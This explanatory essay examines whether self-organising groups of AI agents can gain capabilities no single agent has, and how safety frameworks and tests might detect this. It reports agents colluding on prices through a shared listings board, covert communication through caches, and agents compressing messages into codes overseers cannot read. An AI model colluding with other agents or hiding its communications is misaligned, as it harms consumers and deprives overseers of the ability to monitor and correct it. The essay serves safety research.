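# Whether uncoordinated AI agents can organise themselves into something more capable, and how that could be detected

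## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps towards a goal. Companies now run agents in large numbers, and many can reach one another through shared files, forums and online services. Researchers have begun to study such groups, and one open question is whether agents that nobody directs can organise themselves into something more capable than any single agent.

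Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand agents one at a time on a difficult task, and every one fails. Could the same agents pass if they could communicate, and if so, would anyone notice?

### Agents, channels and teams

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, breaks the agent's loop into steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The computing an agent uses is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes.

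Reid and colleagues use human terms like "plan" and "negotiate" only to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent plans, in this sense, if it produces output that we would associate with planning in a person. Such behavioural definitions are enough for the question about groups.

Some channels between agents are built for communication, such as protocols that carry requests from one agent to another, or a forum that a researcher sets up for a group. Others are accidental, such as a cache (a store of recently fetched data, kept to avoid fetching it again) that engineers built only for speed, but where two agents may be able to leave text for each other. Shared state means any storage that several agents can write to and read from, whether or not anyone meant it for messages. Agents can also make their own channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a message board in July 2026.

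Agents can be in contact without exchanging messages. In a pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board. A listed price is a trace of what one agent has done, and other agents can respond to it. A collective is therefore a set of agents whose actions depend on one another's messages or traces.

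In a directed team, a person, a program or a designated lead agent sets the roles or tasks. In decentralised coordination, the agents adjust to one another without a human or a built-in controller assigning the work. This is harder for current agents. Anthropic reports that they work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, exchanging defined requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

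Real cases mix the two. In a group that starts without a leader, one agent may begin posting a list of jobs for the others to take, and the group soon looks like a directed team. The agents still organised themselves, because nobody appointed that agent to lead. Researchers can also create a mixture by letting agents divide up a job themselves but appointing a separate agent to judge the results.

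The label also doesn't determine how well a group will do. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game under three different prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together, another prescribed what kinds of team to form, and the third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were all bad, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

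### Measuring the gain

To find out what contact adds, one has to compare the collective with the same agents working apart. The coordination gain is

G = S_contact(n, B) − S_apart(n, B)

where n is the number of agents, B is their total budget in tokens, and S is the score on some task. The second term is the uncoordinated baseline: the same number of agents, with the same total budget, working without contact. G can be negative. Agents spend tokens reading one another's posts, and they can get in one another's way. In the game-building project the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished program fell as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for the older models.

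The baseline is easy to underestimate. Take a task that a single agent completes once in a thousand attempts. A tester who tries it ten times will see nothing but failures about 99 times in 100. Yet a thousand agents working apart, each making one independent attempt, will produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. If a thousand agents in contact succeed 70 per cent of the time, the coordination gain is seven points, and scale accounts for the rest. (This assumes that somebody, or some program, can pick out the one success among all the failures. For software that either runs or doesn't, that is easy. For a research idea it may be most of the work.)

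People use "jump" in several senses in this area. They may mean any large gain, such as G reaching forty points, even if G rose steadily as the group grew. They may mean a sudden gain, where forty agents in contact do no better than forty separate agents, but fifty in contact do far better than fifty separate ones. Testing the smaller group would then not reveal the gain in the larger one. Or they may mean success at a task that separate agents almost never complete. This last kind of gain can be small in points, but going from zero to 4 per cent on a very dangerous task may matter more than going from 50 to 90 per cent on a harmless one.

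The term "capability jump" is best kept for results that would surprise a tester, either a large coordination gain that appears over a small change in conditions or success at a task the baseline almost never completes. A large gain that grows smoothly is important too, but testers should be able to predict it from measurements on smaller groups.

The simplest way for a group to succeed where every member fails is for the members to hold different pieces of the answer. Say two agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the task is to say whether the two coins match. Either result alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. Synergy is information about an outcome that agents hold jointly and that none of them holds alone.

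Anthropic tested a looser version of the same situation. Researchers gave groups of four agents a decision, such as hiring someone or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts came close to 100 per cent. Most of these groups therefore failed even though their members together had the necessary information and a way to share it.

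### How safety frameworks treat groups of agents

All this bears on catastrophic risk because of how laboratories decide what they can safely release. They test a model for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with thresholds they have set in advance, and add safeguards or hold the model back if it crosses one. If a capability can belong to a group without belonging to any member, every one of those test results can be correct and the laboratory can still miss it. (The boldest version of this worry is the patchwork AGI hypothesis, on which general intelligence itself first appears in a group of lesser agents.)

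The choice of what to test also has effects well beyond the companies that made it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have followed Anthropic in adopting such a framework, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly assess single models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels as the minimal capabilities "a model must possess" to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Most of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise describe what "the model" can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for "AI systems", but the company promises evidence about capabilities and behaviour "for each in-scope model" and expects to analyse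 models together only where they are similar. In practice, too, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gave the company's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", to one named model.

The laboratories consider the systems people build with their models, as well as the models themselves. Google adds software and extra computing to its tests to approximate the systems that others are likely to make from the model. OpenAI covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, including agents it uses only internally, and treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge later. A directed team of agents that a laboratory builds and launches could therefore fall within the existing rules.

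Frameworks like OpenAI's fit a self-organising collective less well, because nobody decides to deploy it and so there is no date by which somebody has to test it. OpenAI extends its framework to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, and one could argue that giving thousands of agents a shared forum is such a change. That argument is harder to make for a cache that no one thought of as a communication channel.

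The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to covering groups of agents, since they depend partly on results. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Replacing a whole research staff would presumably take many agents, and a doubling counts however those agents organise themselves. Google has a similar pair of thresholds and expects any speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". But a speed-up can be measured only after it has happened, and this measure covers only AI research.

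None of the thresholds in the three documents concerns what interacting agents can do together. OpenAI's document comes closest with a research category that includes a model "colluding with oversight models", but that concerns evading supervision rather than joint capability. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, list among their concerns agent populations that acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its document. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That moves the check earlier, but it applies to a training run rather than a population of agents.

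### Telling coordination from scale and from common cause

Measuring what groups can do is difficult partly because a group usually has more of everything than a single agent, so it might have succeeded even if its members had no contact with each other.

Anthropic's search for security flaws in software is a good example. The researchers gave 45 agents identical prompts, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine, and compared them with independent agents, each assigned a section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. This nearly thirteenfold difference looks like a jump.

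However, the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens against the independent agents' 3.2, which reduces its advantage to threefold. The group could also search anywhere, while the researchers restricted the independent agents to each project's core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside those directories. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Half of the group's 266 flaws is still about five per million tokens, against three for the independent agents, so there may be a modest gain from coordination. Running 45 agents with 27 million tokens and no forum, free to search anywhere, would settle whether there is.

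The agents in the group built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search, which may well be right, but we can't tell from these numbers.

The other problem is common cause. Agents may behave alike because they share a model, a prompt or a task, without influencing one another. In an early version of the game-building project, 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An observer who knew nothing about language models would probably suspect that the agents had communicated. Anthropic attributes the match to the tendency of copies of one model to do the same thing in the same situation, even when they have a vast range of options.

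Common cause alone can have large effects. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other means to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Many agents can cause such a flood without coordinating, simply by making the same bad choice, though from outside it might look like a coordinated attack.

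The matched prices in the pricing game are a harder case. Anthropic calls them collusion through the listings board, where the agents could see one another's prices. But identical agents with identical costs and aims might settle on the same price without looking at the board. An experimenter could test this by hiding the board and checking whether the prices still match, or by changing one agent's price and checking whether the others follow.

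Common cause also makes the baseline unreliable, because the figure of 63 per cent above assumed that the thousand attempts were independent. If all the agents get stuck at the same point for the same reason, a thousand of them may do hardly better than one. A single forum post in which an agent claims one approach and leaves other approaches to the rest could then produce a large gain, merely by stopping them from repeating it. This would be a true coordination gain by the formula. But an experimenter might get much the same result with no contact between the agents, by giving each a different starting point. A careful comparison therefore needs a second baseline, in which the agents work separately from deliberately varied prompts.

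## The argument that a group of agents could cross a threshold no member reaches

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one AI system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI could instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It is an ambitious version of the simpler claim that a group of agents can have a dangerous ability that no member has alone. The simpler claim could be true even if the hypothesis is wrong.

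### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current models. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then get an easy one badly wrong. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around them, which developers often tune for one kind of work at the expense of others. In a large enough group, one agent's strengths might make up for another's weaknesses.

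Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. They expect this demand to produce a great many specialised agents, much as a market economy produces specialised firms.

The specialists also need ways to find and use one another. The Model Context Protocol, a recent standard, connects AI systems to tools and data, and another, Agent2Agent, connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. While agents are hard to connect, the network stays sparse and develops general ability later. If connecting them became almost effortless, the network could grow dense before anyone had built safeguards for it.

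One example given for this argument is a team of agents that writes a financial report. A lead agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the key figures from the filings, and a third to analyse the trends in code, then writes up the results. Together they can produce a report that no member could produce alone. But this team is directed, and it isn't obvious that the job needs four agents, because the helpers differ mainly in their tools and a developer could give all the tools to one agent.

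The hypothesis also allows for networks with no lead agent, in which agents borrow or buy skills from one another. The paper calls this only "not inconceivable". General ability might build up gradually, or it could arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning work. Either way, it might not be clear when the network had become generally capable. The paper's proposed sign is a network that routinely solves problems no single member can solve, across enough subjects to count as general.

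### Joint capability

A small model shows how the argument works. Give each agent a score for each skill, and suppose a group can always use its best member for each part of a job. The group can then do a task if, for every skill k that the task needs,

max_i c_ik ≥ r_k

where c_ik is agent i's score on skill k and r_k is the level required. Say a task requires 7 in coding and 7 in planning. An agent that scores 8 in coding and 3 in planning will fail, and so will an agent that scores 3 and 8. Together they succeed, although neither has improved at anything.

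Reid and colleagues use "joint capability" to mean a dangerous ability that arises when specialised agents interact, even though no single agent has crossed a risk threshold. They credit the warning to Tomašev and colleagues. In the example, a laboratory that tested each agent separately on the task would record only two failures.

A group of agents can have joint capabilities without having goals as a group. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), emergent dangerous capabilities and emergent dangerous goals are separate risks, and a group's goals can be described without reference to its abilities. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simple systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose abilities and goals both differ from those of every member. One of its examples is a group of agents that combine harmless abilities to carry out a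 cyberattack. It cites Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) for this, but in that work a human adversary combines safe models in order to misuse them. The work therefore supports the claim that abilities can add up, but not the claim that agents would combine them unprompted.

The model also favours groups by assuming that the agents can tell which of them is best at what, and that nothing gets lost when work changes hands. Most of Anthropic's four-agent groups failed at something like this, choosing wrongly even though they had all the facts between them.

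### Services, collectives and superintelligence

The idea that general ability could exist without a general agent is older than today's language models. Most earlier work on superintelligence had imagined a single mind pursuing its goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed analysing AI systems by the research that produces them and the tasks they perform. A collection of services could then have general intelligence even if each service did a limited job. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler's description of agents as "a class of service-providing products", meaning that agents are one option among many.

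Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considers a different kind of group, whose members are all generally intelligent and fairly similar. They might start as copies of one AGI, because whoever trained it would want to run it many times, and copies that shared what they learned would get more done. Ngo compares such a group to humans from the point of view of chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans building up a culture were.

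*AGIs as collectives* also contains a good argument against groups. The parts of a single system are trained to work closely together, so they probably cooperate more efficiently than separate agents can. Ngo thinks doubling the size of one person's brain would achieve far more than pairing that person with a colleague. The group's advantage is flexibility, since its members can reorganise how they work together, which is easier than changing a brain.

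In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start where the patchwork hypothesis ends and ask how agents that already have human-level general intelligence might become a superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. The agents might organise without central control, trading with one another and coordinating through prices and auctions. They might instead be run centrally by an AI chief executive. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people and so needs layers of managers, but an AI could in some sense talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organisation in different situations.

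Evidence for one of these accounts doesn't always support the others. The groups that Drexler and Tomašev describe gain capability from differences between their members, while Ngo's gains it from numbers and shared learning. A finding that a thousand copies of one agent work well together would support Ngo's account but have little bearing on whether a patchwork of specialists could become general.

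### Whether near-copies gain anything

The comparison with firms and markets is weakest on specialisation. People specialise partly because a trade takes years to learn and nobody has time to learn them all. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather food. An AI agent can often switch trades when given a new prompt. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's groups "often superficial", and attribute many of the efficiency gains to agents working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether near-identical language models can achieve real synergy.

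In the skill model, a group of agents with identical scores cannot cross a threshold that no member reaches. If every agent scores 5 in coding and 5 in planning, a thousand of them together still score 5 in each.

The model doesn't account for differences in what copies have read, though. A large piece of software may not fit into one agent's context (the text it can take in at once), but a hundred copies could each study a part and report what they found. The group could then do a job too large for any single copy, even if none has a special skill. This is close to Ngo's argument about shared knowledge, and it seems to be the best reason to expect gains from copies.

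Voting is a less convincing reason to think a group could cross such a threshold. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided each voter is right more often than not and errs independently. If 101 such agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. The voters also never have to communicate, so even the 98 per cent counts as part of the baseline for uncoordinated agents.

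Tomašev and colleagues say AI groups have an advantage because their members may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict. This is in some tension with the rest of the patchwork argument, because the more alike the agents are, the less they have to offer one another. Developers could make the copies differ by training them for different jobs or giving them different data, though this would add some expense.

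### If one model soon has all the skills

The evidence of unevenness is quickly going out of date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Tomašev and colleagues put it below three hours for most models, but the evaluator METR has since measured time horizons well past three hours for newer ones. Long software tasks are only one part of general ability, but if single models keep improving like this, one of them may well become general before any network does.

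Falling prices also weaken the case for specialists. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. At those rates, a general model that costs ten times as much as a specialist today would reach the specialist's current price in about 11 to 17 months. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialist may still be slightly cheaper by then. But the saving has to exceed the cost of finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the work. Suppose a job costs $1.00 with a general model and $0.30 with a specialist, of which $0.20 is for the handover. If both models become ten times cheaper but the handover still costs $0.20, the job costs $0.10 with the general model and $0.21 with the specialist.

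The handover would also get cheaper if it consisted only of tokens, but human approval and contracts probably won't fall in price at the same rate. In the comments on the 2020 essay, Ngo doubted that coordination costs would be decisive and expected differences in intelligence between AGIs to matter more.

So the claim that general ability will come *first* from a network looks weaker than it did in 2025. The claim that a group of agents could do things no member can do alone looks more plausible, because agents differ in access as well as skill. A bank's agent can't read a hospital's records, however intelligent the underlying model becomes. Agents with different owners will continue to have different data, permissions and money, and some harmful tasks may require a combination that no single owner has. Tests of a model in isolation would not reveal this joint capability, because it depends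 on which other agents the model can reach.

### Whether economic pressure favours directed teams

Most of the economic argument supports teams of some kind, but it gives little reason to expect leaderless ones. A company that pays for work generally wants someone to set a budget, check the result and take responsibility for it. Tomašev and colleagues themselves expect progress to consist largely of better systems for routing work between agents, with people orchestrating and verifying the work. They prioritise spontaneous networks because nobody would be able to build safeguards into them, which is a reason to study these networks but not to think them likely.

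Leaderless coordination is perhaps most likely between teams of agents directed by different companies, because there may be nobody directing how the teams interact. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of agents by whether someone designed them and by how freely they connect to the outside world. If nobody intervenes, the default is an undesigned economy with no barriers, in which agents simply take part in the human economy.

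The premise that protocols make it easier for agents to deal with strangers is only partly right, because so far they have done more to help agents connect than to help them trust each other. Reid and colleagues report that vendors may implement standards differently, and that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. They advise companies to treat every unknown agent there as a possible adversary. An experiment they cite supports this caution, since adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

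Agents are building more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on Model Context Protocol servers, which give agents access to tools. The share of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Coding agents wrote most of the servers with these signs, presumably often because a person asked them to, so the rise is evidence of growing shared infrastructure rather than of agents organising themselves.

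### Whether groups of limited agents could be safer

A network might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers could regulate the exchanges between agents, which they can see, where they would otherwise have to align the hidden workings of one large model. They propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, a tamper-proof log records what it does, and automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when, for instance, transactions surge.
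- **Standards for individual agents.** An agent must meet requirements for alignment and resistance to attack before it can enter, and overseers must be able to shut it down.
- **Monitoring.** Overseers look for sudden jumps in what the group can solve, and for clusters of agents that settle into a stable "intelligence core".
- **Outside regulation.** This includes liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power any group can accumulate.

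Many of these measures still need developing, according to the paper. It also acknowledges a conflict between safety and usefulness, since an agent economy has value only if it can affect the world, and every connection that lets it do so is a possible way out of the sandbox. The sandbox also protects only against agents inside it, and the default economy has no sandbox.

Hyland and colleagues go further and recommend that developers build groups of deliberately limited agents rather than one broad model. A company's assistant, for example, should be split into separate agents for reading private data, taking in untrusted web pages and sending messages, and the agent that proposes an action should not be the one that approves it. Investigators could then trace a failure to a component. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will be less generally capable for the same amount of computing,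 and that some work, such as open-ended research, may need a general agent.

This position relies on the same mechanism as joint capability. A designer of limited agents would build a pair like the one that scores 8 and 3, and 3 and 8, and someone testing each agent alone would miss what the two can do together. Hyland and colleagues note that several limited abilities may combine into an unsafe one, so their safety case depends on who controls the contact between agents. They say that communication must stay in channels that people can read and that someone monitors. Whatever assigns the work must also have limited powers, or it becomes the broad model they were trying to avoid. If agents can also leave text for one another in a forgotten cache, limiting each agent no longer limits what the group can do.

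The components also have to fail independently. Suppose a harmful action goes ahead only if a planning agent proposes it and a checking agent misses it, and each of these happens once in a hundred cases. If the failures are independent, the harm occurs once in ten thousand cases. If both agents run on the same model and share a blind spot, the rate could be close to once in a hundred. So the near-copies that companies find cheapest to run are the least suitable for catching each other's errors.

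Keeping messages readable may be hard too. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that restricting how much data agents can exchange would make them easier to interpret. Donald Hobson, a commenter, replied that agents short of bandwidth would compress their messages until the messages looked like noise to anyone without the key. Hyland and colleagues list preventing such codes as an unsolved problem. They also concede that most networks of agents are forming around systems that nobody designed to be limited.

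## Mathematical models of gradual and sudden gains

For simple enough groups, one can calculate how much the group gains from contact between agents and whether the gain is gradual or sudden. The calculation starts with agents that have no contact.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier figure of 63 per cent for a thousand separate agents comes from a general formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

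1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in n = 300 attempts is about 95 per cent, without any coordination. This chance rises smoothly with more attempts, since every further 69 attempts halve the remaining chance of failure. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated attempts can bring AI models' success rates on hard mathematics and software tasks close to 100 per cent.

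The formula overestimates success when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose one task in ten has a success rate of 10 per cent and the other nine have a rate of 0.1 per cent. The average is about 1.1 per cent, from which the formula predicts that 300 attempts at each task will solve 96 per cent of the tasks. They actually solve about a third, because most of the successes are on the easy tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the error is always an overestimate.

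*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the shape of the true curve for tests that contain many nearly impossible tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts falls roughly as n^(−a), where a depends on how common the nearly impossible tasks are. If a is one half, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. A tester who puts an average success rate into the simple formula will therefore overestimate what separate agents can do and underestimate what contact between them adds.

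### Passing on finished steps

Suppose a task has five steps that must be done in order, and each attempt at a step succeeds one time in ten. An agent that must complete all five steps in one go succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 tries. With 300 isolated agents each trying once, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.3 per cent.

Let the same agents save each finished step where the others can find it. They make 60 attempts at the first step, pass on one that worked, make 60 attempts at the second, and so on. The chance that they finish the chain is

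(1 − 0.9^60)^5 ≈ 0.99

The group and the isolated agents do a similar amount of work. The group makes 300 attempts at single steps, and the isolated agents make about 333, because nine in ten of them fail at the first step and stop.

| Isolated agents, or shared attempts at a step | Success apart | Success when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 52% |
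| 200 | 0.2% | 93% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 99% |

The right-hand column rises steeply but smoothly, so someone who had measured the sharing group at 50 and 100 attempts could roughly predict the result at 200. Adding the channel has a much more sudden effect. Giving 300 agents a shared folder takes them from almost certain failure to almost certain success. This is a capability jump by the earlier definition, although no agent has become better at any step.

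The calculation works only if the steps are separable, checkable and transferable. If an agent can do the third step only while the first two are still in its context, the steps aren't separable and the odds go back to one in 100,000.

The checker has to be very accurate. Suppose it passes every correct step but also accepts one bad attempt in ten. Bad attempts are nine times as common as good ones, so nearly half of the accepted steps are wrong, and a finished chain is correct only about 4 per cent of the time. To be about 90 per cent sure of the result, the group needs a checker that accepts no more than one bad attempt in 400. Software tests and proof checkers may be that strict, but Bay and Yearick note that most tasks have no such checker.

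Transfer also uses tokens. If reading up on the earlier steps takes as many tokens as attempting the next one, the same budget allows only 150 attempts, and success falls to about 81 per cent.

Sharing also produces large gains only when no single agent has the resources to do the whole job. An agent that can check its own work can also save it, retry whatever failed, and finish the chain in 50 attempts on average. If each isolated agent had a limit of 50 attempts, it would finish 57 per cent of the time, and at least one of 300 such agents would almost certainly succeed. Sharing helps in the example because each isolated agent can make only about one attempt. Large gains of this kind are therefore likely on jobs that are too long for any one agent's limit or context, or whose steps need different access.

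### Agents that err together

The five-step figures also assume that attempts are independent, which attempts by copies of one model may not be.

Statisticians measure how far agents err together with a correlation, r. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then r is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When each agent is right with probability p, the share of n agents that are right has variance

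(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent agents would have only the first part, p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated agents give an average that is exactly as steady as one from

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. At r = 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten. A million are also worth about ten, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r. Leslie Kish published the correction in 1965 for surveys, where members of one household tend to resemble each other.

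Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.97 among answers from one model. At these correlations, any number of answers is worth fewer than two independent ones. Mixing models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different models used as judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models are more correlated when the models are more capable.

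A thousand similar agents can still do more than ten can, because the formula applies to averages, which Bay and Yearick distinguish from the chance of at least one success. In the earlier mixed test, where one task in ten is easy, the differences in difficulty produce a correlation of about 0.08, so a thousand attempts at each task are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones for estimating the average score. Yet those thousand attempts produce at least one success on 67 per cent of the tasks, while 12 independent attempts at the average rate would do so on 12 per cent. Agents that search for a solution, with a good checker to recognise it, can keep improving as more are added, long after agents that pool their opinions have stopped.

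### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, rests on an exact formula for the reliability of a majority. If an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as voters join. If p is below one half it falls towards 0, so a large group of poor voters is worse than a single one.

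The first of these conclusions fails if the votes are not independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if r stays above zero, the variance of the share of correct votes never drops below p(1 − p)r, however many voters there are. Adding agents then stops making the majority more reliable.

How much accuracy the group loses depends on more than r. Suppose each agent is right 60 per cent of the time and r is 0.1. If the agents' chances of being right rise and fall together from question to question, following a bell curve, Bay and Yearick's approximation gives a ceiling of about 74 per cent for a majority vote. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a different pattern, in which all the agents cast the same vote on one question in ten and vote independently on the rest. The correlation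 is again 0.1, but a large group's majority vote now reaches 96 per cent accuracy, because it is right 60 per cent of the time when the agents all vote the same way and nearly always when they vote independently. So the rule that a thousand agents are worth ten describes how steady their average is, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often their vote will be right.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that when the wrong answers scatter, the right one can win with a minority of the votes. Bay and Yearick found this when a small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20 per cent of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45 per cent. At least one attempt was right on 88 per cent, so a perfect checker would have scored nearly twice as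 high as voting.

Contact between voters may do harm. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research on social influence in which people's estimates converged without becoming more accurate. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the effective-size formula to agents' final answers after a debate, so its r includes any agreement that the debate produced. A debate that raised r from 0.1 to 0.2 without teaching the agents anything would reduce the group's maximum effective size from ten independent voters to five.

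### Serial work and the cost of talking

Some work has to wait for other work. Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors, gives the most that n workers can speed up a fixed job:

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. If f is 95 per cent, no number of workers can make the job more than 20 times faster. If f is half, the limit is two.

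The five-step chain has such a limit. A lone agent that saves its progress needs 50 attempts on average. Any number of agents can try the same step at once, but none can start a step before someone has finished the previous one. The group therefore needs at least five rounds and can be at most ten times faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats such dependence between steps as a hard limit on what parallel computing can achieve.

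The bound applies to a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes what happens when extra processors take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A thousand agents might be no faster than one at a strictly serial task, but they could do a thousand such tasks in the same time.

Amdahl's law leaves out the overhead of communication. If every pair of n agents communicates directly, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 10 for five agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one leader relays everything, the group needs only n − 1. A shared board replaces private conversations, but agents still have to read it. If a thousand agents each post 100 tokens and everyone reads everything, each agent reads about 100,000 tokens and the group reads 100 million. Unless the agents read selectively, a group that grows tenfold will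 read about a hundred times as much.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on teams of one to five agents. Each team worked through 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. When the researchers assigned the work in advance, teams gained most on jobs with few dependencies and hardly anything on the most serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. Most teams fell short of the law's upper limit on speedup.

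Teams that had to divide the work themselves did worse than teams with assigned work. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, against 1.36 times, and their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the code those functions depended on existed. Token use rose with team size, but speed didn't. The self-organised teams' one advantage was that they lost less time waiting for slow members, because an idle agent could pick up unfinished work.

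This is a fair test of coordination overhead, but it used jobs that one agent could finish alone, so it could measure only speed and expense. It doesn't rule out a gain like the one in the five-step example. The test also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which newer models now outperform.

### A threshold in layered voting

None of the curves so far has a point at which the group's behaviour changes in kind. Liu and colleagues found one in a model of hierarchical voting. Agents at the bottom of a tree vote yes or no, every b of them send their votes to an agent above, and that agent passes on the majority view to the next layer. Call an agent's edge the amount by which it beats a coin toss, so that 51 per cent accuracy is an edge of 0.02. Each layer multiplies a small edge by

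α = g × (r + (1 − r)m)

Here m is the factor by which a majority of b independent votes amplifies a small edge. For groups of three, m is 1.5. The correlation r weakens this amplification. The factor g is the fraction of the edge that remains after agents read the message, and it equals 1 − 2e if they misread a share e of the votes they receive.

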